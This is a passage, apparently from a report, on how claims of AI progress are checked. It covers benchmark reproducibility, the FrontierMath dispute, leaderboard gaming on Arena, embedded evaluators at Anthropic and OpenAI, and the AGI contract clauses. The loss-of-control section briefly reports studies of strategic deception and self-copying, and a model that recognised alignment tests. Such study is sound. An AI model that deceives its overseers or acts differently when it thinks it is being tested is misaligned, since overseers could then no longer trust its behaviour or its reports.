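For some of these subjects, the International Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a first draft for comment in January 2026. The two documents share three design principles: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. NIST's draft covers agent testing in more detail and includes a section on analysing and reporting results, which advises evaluators to share details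 of the evaluation and qualify their claims. Both documents are advisory, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

### Repetition, reproduction and replication

In a repetition, the same team reruns a test on the same system, which shows how much the score varies by chance. In a reproduction, other people run that test on that system, and may discover a coding error or an undisclosed setting. In a replication, researchers test the same claim with new items or new participants, as with GSM1k and the rebuilt ImageNet test. Some fields swap the last two terms. A successful reproduction doesn't show that a test is sound, because a second team running a poor test will get much the same misleading score.

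AI results are rarely reproduced. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had scores from only one party. They could compare the same measure across several organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold. The share is only 7.2 percent when every pair with more than one reporter is counted, so the size of the problem depends on which results are treated as comparable. Some of the disagreements are also noise, because the threshold does not depend on the size of the test. If a model with an 80 percent chance of answering each item correctly took a 100-item test twice, its scores would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time.

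Several things can prevent a reproduction even when the original report is complete:

- **Withdrawn models.** During the export-control order of June 2026, customers could not have rerun any test of Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. When a company retires a model, the loss is usually permanent. If the evaluator published the logs, outsiders can still check the scoring and the analysis, though not the run. Models with public parameters avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy.
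- **Silent updates.** As well as changing under the same name, a model can perform differently from one provider to another, for instance because one of them stores its parameters less precisely to save memory.
- **Secret test sets.** Only the owner of the items, or someone the owner trusts, can run the test.

The International Network advises evaluators to check for a badly served model by comparing its results on a small exploratory set with published scores. It suggests two to five items, enough to notice a model that produces nonsense but too few to notice one that has become moderately worse. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80 to 60 percent would still get at least four of five items right about a third of the time. A few hundred items, kept aside and rerun before each evaluation, would be a much better check.

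### Secret or open items

Secret test items are hard to train on, but outsiders cannot check them for wrong answers or shortcuts. Since contamination can ruin a test permanently, it makes sense to keep the items secret while the test is in use, provided that the owner gives outsiders some other way to inspect it.

One way to let outsiders check a private benchmark is to publish a random sample of its items. If 5 percent of a large benchmark is faulty, a sample of 50 has a better than 90 percent chance of including at least one faulty item. The sample must be random. Outsiders can see from ARC-AGI-3's public games what the games look like, but those games are easier and so a poor guide to the private set's difficulty. The owner can also let independent experts inspect the whole set, or publish all the items once a newer set has replaced them. The card-game test avoids the choice between secrecy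 and outside checking, because its published program generates new games after registration.

The test's owner also has to disclose who can see the items. A company whose model is being tested may have access to them even when the public does not, as happened with FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which leading models scored below 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 percent. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known.

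OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this arrangement until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on this material.

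No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its agreement not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check. An agreement like this also does not stop a company from gaining an advantage in other ways, such as by using the problems to choose between model versions or prompts.

Epoch responded by publicly describing OpenAI's access and, as a further safeguard, preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. Epoch also tested models itself, and it measured a score of about 10 percent for o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. OpenAI's 25 percent may still have been accurate, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing, and Epoch had used a newer and larger set of problems. Epoch's test was therefore not a reproduction of OpenAI's, and nobody outside OpenAI could carry one out because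 the December model was never released.

The reserved problems would allow a simple check on later scores, such as the 97.6 percent that OpenAI reported for Astra on the hardest tier. If a company's model does much better on problems whose solutions the company has seen than on equally difficult ones whose solutions it hasn't, the company's access may have helped. With only 50 reserved problems, though, the check could miss a ten-point advantage.

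### Grading a body of studies

A claim about AGI will usually rest on many studies of uneven quality. Counting the supporting studies gives a careless study the same weight as a careful one. Reviewers in medicine grade the evidence instead, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for the risk that developers will become unable to predict or steer an AI system.

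They identified eight properties that could contribute to this risk, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers, and collected 19 studies of them. Three of the researchers separately graded each study's construct, content and external validity (whether it measured the property, covered all of it, and would hold outside the experiment) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The majority decided each grade, and the grades then determined a verdict on the study:

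| Grades | Study supports the property | Study counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| Mostly "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Mostly "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

Another rule combines the studies of each property. A "highly plausible" verdict requires at least one study at that level and none with evidence against the property. If about as many weak studies support a property as oppose it, the property is rated speculative. Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception, were rated weakly plausible. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity, mostly because researchers had tested the models in artificial situations.

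"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the property is. Uuk and colleagues stress that for the most dangerous abilities, such as uncontrolled copying, researchers may never be able to run a realistic test responsibly, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger is real.

Such grades can become outdated quickly. One example is the verdict on situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances. Three studies found evidence for it and three found evidence against it. The strongest of the six was against, so the overall verdict was "weakly implausible". But the studies covered models available up to mid-2025, well before a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but the old verdict is probably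 wrong for current models.

The method has other weaknesses, several of which Uuk and colleagues acknowledge. They chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. The graders also saw assessments written by AI models, so their judgements were not fully independent. A single grade of "insufficient" puts a study with a clear positive result in the same category as one that found nothing. The list of questions also omits statistical precision, which medical reviewers routinely grade. The method's great advantage is that its rules are public, so critics can change a grade and see how the verdict changes. Stricter grading changes the verdict on situational awareness to "highly implausible", while more generous grading could change it to "weakly plausible".

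The same rules can help assess a claim about AGI, such as the claim that Astra learns unfamiliar tasks as well as the median adult, with its ARC-AGI-3 score as the evidence. A reviewer might rate construct validity "reasonable", because the player has to work out each new game without instructions. Content validity would be rated "caution" because the test contains only games, and so would external validity, because most real tasks lack fixed rules and definite goals. The verdict would be "weakly plausible". More games of the same type would not improve it, but studies of people and models learning real office procedures might.

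### Who can check a company's claims

Anyone with access to a released model can test it on public benchmark items, and organisations such as ARC Prize and Epoch can also test it on private ones. Government institutes sometimes get a model before its release or with its safeguards off. But outsiders usually cannot search the training data, count the runs that the company discarded, or find out how much its staff helped with a discovery, because that information is in the company's own records.

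Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The argument is about safety, but such evaluators could also check the background to a claim of progress.

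#### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members also received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

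Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Under earlier terms, the company could have blocked publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. The change matters because the public would never see a blocked review, so the published ones could give too favourable a picture.

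METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Redaction is the main weakness of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could disclose this and describe the important redactions in general terms. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether it chose the right one. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with four companies.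 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4 that the missing information could help other developers move faster, and declined to give it to the committee even privately. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

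#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine developers' methods for controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, beginning in early December, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

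| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for the company's own risk team | Agreed models, tests and documents; Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |
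| Delay | First report appeared three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request delays |
| Publication | No veto over conclusions | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic gives evaluators broader access than OpenAI does, though OpenAI involves more organisations. Some researchers consider OpenAI's terms much narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that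 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Transluce's terms contain some good safeguards. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access the company refused, and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. That ban would seriously hinder checking claims of progress, because unreleased models produced both the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 mathematics manuscripts. Outsiders can check those proofs without anyone's permission, but an assessor working under Transluce's terms could not publish how many attempts they took or how much people helped, even if it learned this.

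#### Evidence or judgement

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can "verify" much yet, however good their access. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to disprove, and researchers have no settled methods for testing them. If assessors publish only their overall judgement, other researchers cannot criticise the reasoning, and shared standards will not develop. The same problems apply to claims about AGI. An assessor could verify that a named model had beaten the median adult in a preregistered test, but not that "the AGI era" had begun, even with access to every file at OpenAI.

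Companies have legitimate secrets, so some evidence will stay private. A company could show the same unredacted material to two independent teams and have each reach its conclusions without seeing the other's. Their agreement would not prove them right, since both might be missing the same information, but if they disagreed, readers would know that the verdict depended on who made it. The teams also need the right skills and tests that others can repeat, both of which Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considers important alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

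## Why researchers and companies seldom adopt these methods

Most of the methods for testing a claim of progress are not new, and several take little effort. A researcher can write down a hypothesis and an analysis plan in an afternoon. Yet researchers almost never publish a preregistration for a benchmark, and most benchmarks come without uncertainty estimates. This suggests that researchers gain little from using these methods.

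### What AI conferences reward

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences with fixed deadlines. A team that misses one may wait months for the next, and meanwhile a rival may publish something similar or a new model may make the experiment look dated. The team is therefore tempted to drop a control condition that would take six more weeks. Psychologists publish mainly in journals, which accept submissions all year, so a delay hurts them less. The evidence that deadlines harm evaluation comes more from researchers' experience than from measurement. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists cost and strict timelines among the pressures that influence which work gets done.

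Reviewers' preferences also discourage researchers from adopting these methods. Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI conferences look down on work that repeats or extends earlier studies. Reviewers call it "incremental" or "lacking novelty", and either label usually leads to rejection. By that standard, they might have rejected most of the work on whether infants prefer helpers, since each new study responded to an earlier one.

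Negative results are valued even less. According to Mitchell, researchers who offer deflating explanations of an impressive result get called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and are told that their findings aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. That objection has some merit, since a 2024 model's failure is weak evidence about a 2026 model, but an explanation of the failure can still be useful after the model is replaced. As a graduate student, Mitchell worked with a colleague to test their adviser's widely published hypothesis about genetic algorithms, which are programs that improve solutions by imitating evolution. The hypothesis failed, and their work on why it failed led to a series of papers.

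If negative results go unpublished, the published record is misleading even when every paper is honest, because readers see results only from teams that found an effect, including those that found one by chance. Mitchell often publishes deflating results and so may have encountered this bias more than most researchers, but psychologists have documented the same problem in their own field.

Some remedies already exist. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, accepts papers all year and asks reviewers to focus on whether the evidence supports the claims and give less weight to novelty. Registered reports, which NeurIPS workshops tried in 2020 and 2021, go further because reviewers accept a study before anyone knows the result. Neither helps a young researcher much if employers mainly count papers at the big conferences.

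### Training and cost

Olteanu and colleagues argue that AI researchers usually understand rigor as correct mathematics, large benchmarks and comparisons with many competing methods. None of these requires evidence that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, so a paper can satisfy its reviewers without any argument that its benchmarks measure reasoning. By contrast, Mitchell notes that psychologists who study animals and children are now trained to doubt accepted hypotheses and design controls.

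Olteanu and colleagues propose that rigor should also cover a study's background assumptions, values, concepts, reporting and interpretation. For each, they supply questions, such as whether the researchers clearly defined the construct and justified choosing it. The questions are good, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of measurement to judge the answers. A conference could assign every benchmark paper one reviewer with a background in psychological testing.

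Cost is a bigger obstacle for some evaluators than for others. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare 56 benchmarks. At a rental price of $3 an hour, this would cost about $3,000, not counting fees for commercial models. Human participants cost far more. If each of ARC Prize's 486 testers came for one session, their basic fees alone totaled between $56,000 and $68,000. Few doctoral students could afford that, though it would be a trivial expense for a leading AI company.

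Researchers who pay for a validity study or a human baseline also get only a small part of the benefit, because everyone who uses the benchmark shares it. Research funders could correct this by paying for one large baseline and sharing the individual results, while giving only approved evaluators access to the test items. But cost cannot explain why so many papers omit a margin of error, which takes minutes to calculate.

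### Scores as advertising

Companies have the money to use these methods, but they benefit more from a high score than from an accurate one. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that laboratories at the top of a leaderboard gain downloads, citations and public trust. A correction may come weeks later and reach far fewer people than the score did on launch day.

Branford and Kraft cite Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove, but argue that the system can do harm without it because individually defensible practices add up.

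Companies can choose which results to publish. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left out OpenAI's own test of economic work. This was an obvious result to include because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by such work. Astra may have done badly on the test, or OpenAI may have considered it outdated.

Publishing only selected results can mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose a company's new model is exactly as good as a rival's on 40 benchmarks, and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. If the company publishes only its ten best comparisons, the new model will appear to lead by about 2.5 points on average. If the company had to register its list of benchmarks before testing, readers could ask about the other thirty.

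### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site estimates each model's score from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64 percent of the votes between them, ignoring ties.

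*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that companies could anonymously enter several unreleased versions of a model, see the scores, and release only the best version. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. It found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

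To see how much luck could contribute, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing many versions, but they report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

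LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping uncertainty ranges, that any provider could test several versions, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the cooperation of the companies it ranks.

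The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 such copies would therefore score about 22 points too high on average, through luck alone. LMArena is right that this excess would disappear once enough new people had voted.

Fresh votes do not stop a company from picking the version that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but that is true only if these voters' preferences are a good guide to overall quality. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made of similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. The result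 still suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of request without improving much elsewhere.

The Llama 4 launch was a more direct example. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta's entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that people could download and promised to tighten their rules.

The policy that Arena (2026) published on April 30 adopts only part of what the critics wanted.

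| Recommendation | Policy of April 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish all scores, including those of private versions | Not adopted; the company receives private results confidentially |
| Set a public limit on private versions | Not adopted; companies may test several if there is capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Not adopted; reasons for retirement include newer, better or cheaper models |
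| Show models in a way that quickly reduces uncertainty | Mostly equal exposure, but more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also labels the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This corrects for scores that were high by luck, but readers still cannot find out how many versions a company tried, which would help them judge whether a high score reflects a better model or more attempts.

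### Contracts that depend on AGI

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle whether AGI had been achieved.

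OpenAI and Microsoft have tried two ways of deciding when AGI has been achieved. According to a report from December 2024, a 2023 agreement between them counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it. A very popular narrow product could earn that much, while a generally capable system with strong competitors might not. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

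Under the current published terms, nobody decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. By September, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

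Ending the clause removed a motive for declaring AGI prematurely, but it also removed the only formal procedure for checking such a declaration. If Brockman had formally declared AGI a year earlier, Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to demand evidence, but by September 2026 it had no contractual reason to do so.

Another large payment may still depend on the term "AGI". Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would pay $35 billion of its planned investment only if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. GeekWire found in the filings for the final deal that two events could oblige Amazon to pay before the commitment expires at the end of 2028. One is a stock market listing, and the filings conceal the definition of the other. Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals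 that stop when AGI gets reached." This suggests that the deal has no AGI clause but does not rule one out, because reaching AGI could trigger a payment without ending the deal.

A company's valuation can also give it a reason to keep the definition of AGI vague, even when no contract clause depends on that definition. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and that a vague definition lets them present nearly anything as a step towards it. Investors who want to tie money to AGI could name the test, the pass mark and an independent tester in the contract, so that they know what they are paying for even if other people don't accept the definition.

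### When a test becomes a target

These incentives are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer can raise a score by improving the ability it is meant to measure or by improving something else that affects it, such as the system's familiarity with the test format. If the second is easier, developers under pressure will tend to do more of it, and the score becomes a worse guide to the ability.

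Mathematicians have raised a related complaint about famous open problems, which are much harder to game than a leaderboard. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies harm their field by using such problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, writes that it grew out of a week of discussions and that its signatories felt they had too little time to consult more widely. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within about a week.

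The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems. As summarised in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026), it argues that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful markers of progress because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method that others could use. If a company aims only for the solution, it may produce a correct proof that teaches mathematicians little, and solving the problem would then no longer show progress in understanding.

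In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding change. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully understand. Mathematicians may likewise have to interpret AI proofs together, and Nguyen does not think this is necessarily a defect.

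Nguyen's example shows that a proof can be valuable before any one person understands it all. But people developed the ideas in the classification while writing it, whereas they may have to extract the ideas from an AI proof afterwards. Evaluators could measure how often this works by counting the AI proofs that lead, within a few years, to methods mathematicians use on other problems. For a claim about AGI, the declaration is a reason not to assume that an AI solution implies everything a human solution would have, but it gives no reason to doubt that the problem is solved.

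### The case against reform

Defenders of the current system can point to its record. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 1987, a US defence agency's benchmark for speech recognition showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network with eight layers beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers did not first have to agree on what hearing or vision is. Anyone with a better method could enter and be judged by its score, whatever the experts thought of the method.

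On this view, demanding validity studies, approved protocols and human baselines would add delay and favour large institutions that can handle the paperwork. Rivals also have every reason to expose a flawed test or a false claim, so competition corrects mistakes. Slow studies, such as the biology trial and METR's first study of software developers, describe products that no longer matter, and a developer choosing between two training methods this week needs a quick, rough answer more than a careful one next year.

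This is a good argument about how to build AI. Developers can try a method, watch the score and discard the method if it fails, so an invalid benchmark mostly wastes their own money. Hardt's work suggests that they often need only a correct ranking. But "human-level" and "AGI" describe a level of ability. Investors, employers and governments may act on a claim that a system has reached that level without being able to check it, and they bear much of the harm if it is wrong.

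The record also depends on conditions that hold less well today. ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same images, whereas companies now train on different, undisclosed data. Rivals can reveal the flaws in a public benchmark but not the results that a company never published.

The complaint about speed applies to some methods much more than others. A trial with human participants takes months, but calculating a paired comparison takes minutes. Researchers who preregistered a study for the next eligible model in 2025 or 2026 would typically have waited about ten days for one. Once an evaluator has built a program that generates new card games and measured how well people play them, testing each new model is quick. The frequent release of new models is a reason to invest in reusable tests and baselines, because one-off studies lose their value soonest.

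### How medicine and psychology changed

Medical researchers had a public registry of trials from 2000, but many companies ignored it. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals jointly announced that they would not publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in 2005, and the number of registered trials rose by nearly three quarters in about five months. A 2007 US law then required companies and universities to register most trials of drugs and devices and to report many of the results, with fines for those who did not. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, later extended these requirements to all trials it pays for.

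Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for the effect in large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Registration probably explains part of the drop, because it stopped researchers from switching outcomes, but the most effective treatments may also have come first. The law worked less well where nobody enforced it. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* found that only about 41 percent of trials had reported their results on time. Regulators had not yet fined anyone at that point.

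Psychologists changed their methods without a law requiring it. Journals began offering registered reports in 2013, and hundreds now do. Anne Scheel and colleagues found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers but only 44 percent of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

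AI has weaker versions of the same levers.

| Lever | Medicine and psychology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Medical journals reject unregistered trials | Conferences could set similar rules, but companies can announce results without them |
| Funding | Funders can withhold grants | Public funders can bind universities, but companies finance the leading models |
| Law | Companies must run trials before selling a new drug | The EU sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but a company can claim AGI without submitting evidence |
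| Purchasing | Insurers and health services ask for trial results | Large customers can demand tests on their own tasks |

Conferences could act most easily, for example by rejecting benchmark papers that lack a margin of error or a statement of what the test measures. The medical editors succeeded partly because they acted together. An AI conference that acted alone might lose papers to its competitors, so the largest ones would have to adopt the rule in the same year. Even then, the rule would not bind a company that publishes its results in a launch announcement.

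Governments could regulate those announcements, but existing law is poorly suited to vague ones. US law forbids deceptive advertising, but courts generally tolerate promotional statements that are too vague to disprove. "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably too vague, while "outperforms the median adult on ten faculties" might not be. The law therefore gives companies a reason to stay vague. A government could require any company that claims human-level ability to name the test, the people its AI was compared with and the harness. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could then check the claim, though they currently work there only with the companies' consent.

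Large customers can require better evaluation without waiting for a new law. A health service or a bank can keep a set of its own tasks secret, have its staff do them, and write the pass mark into the contract before testing the seller's model on them. The seller then has a financial reason to care how the model performs on that work, and the customer has a human baseline from the people who do it.
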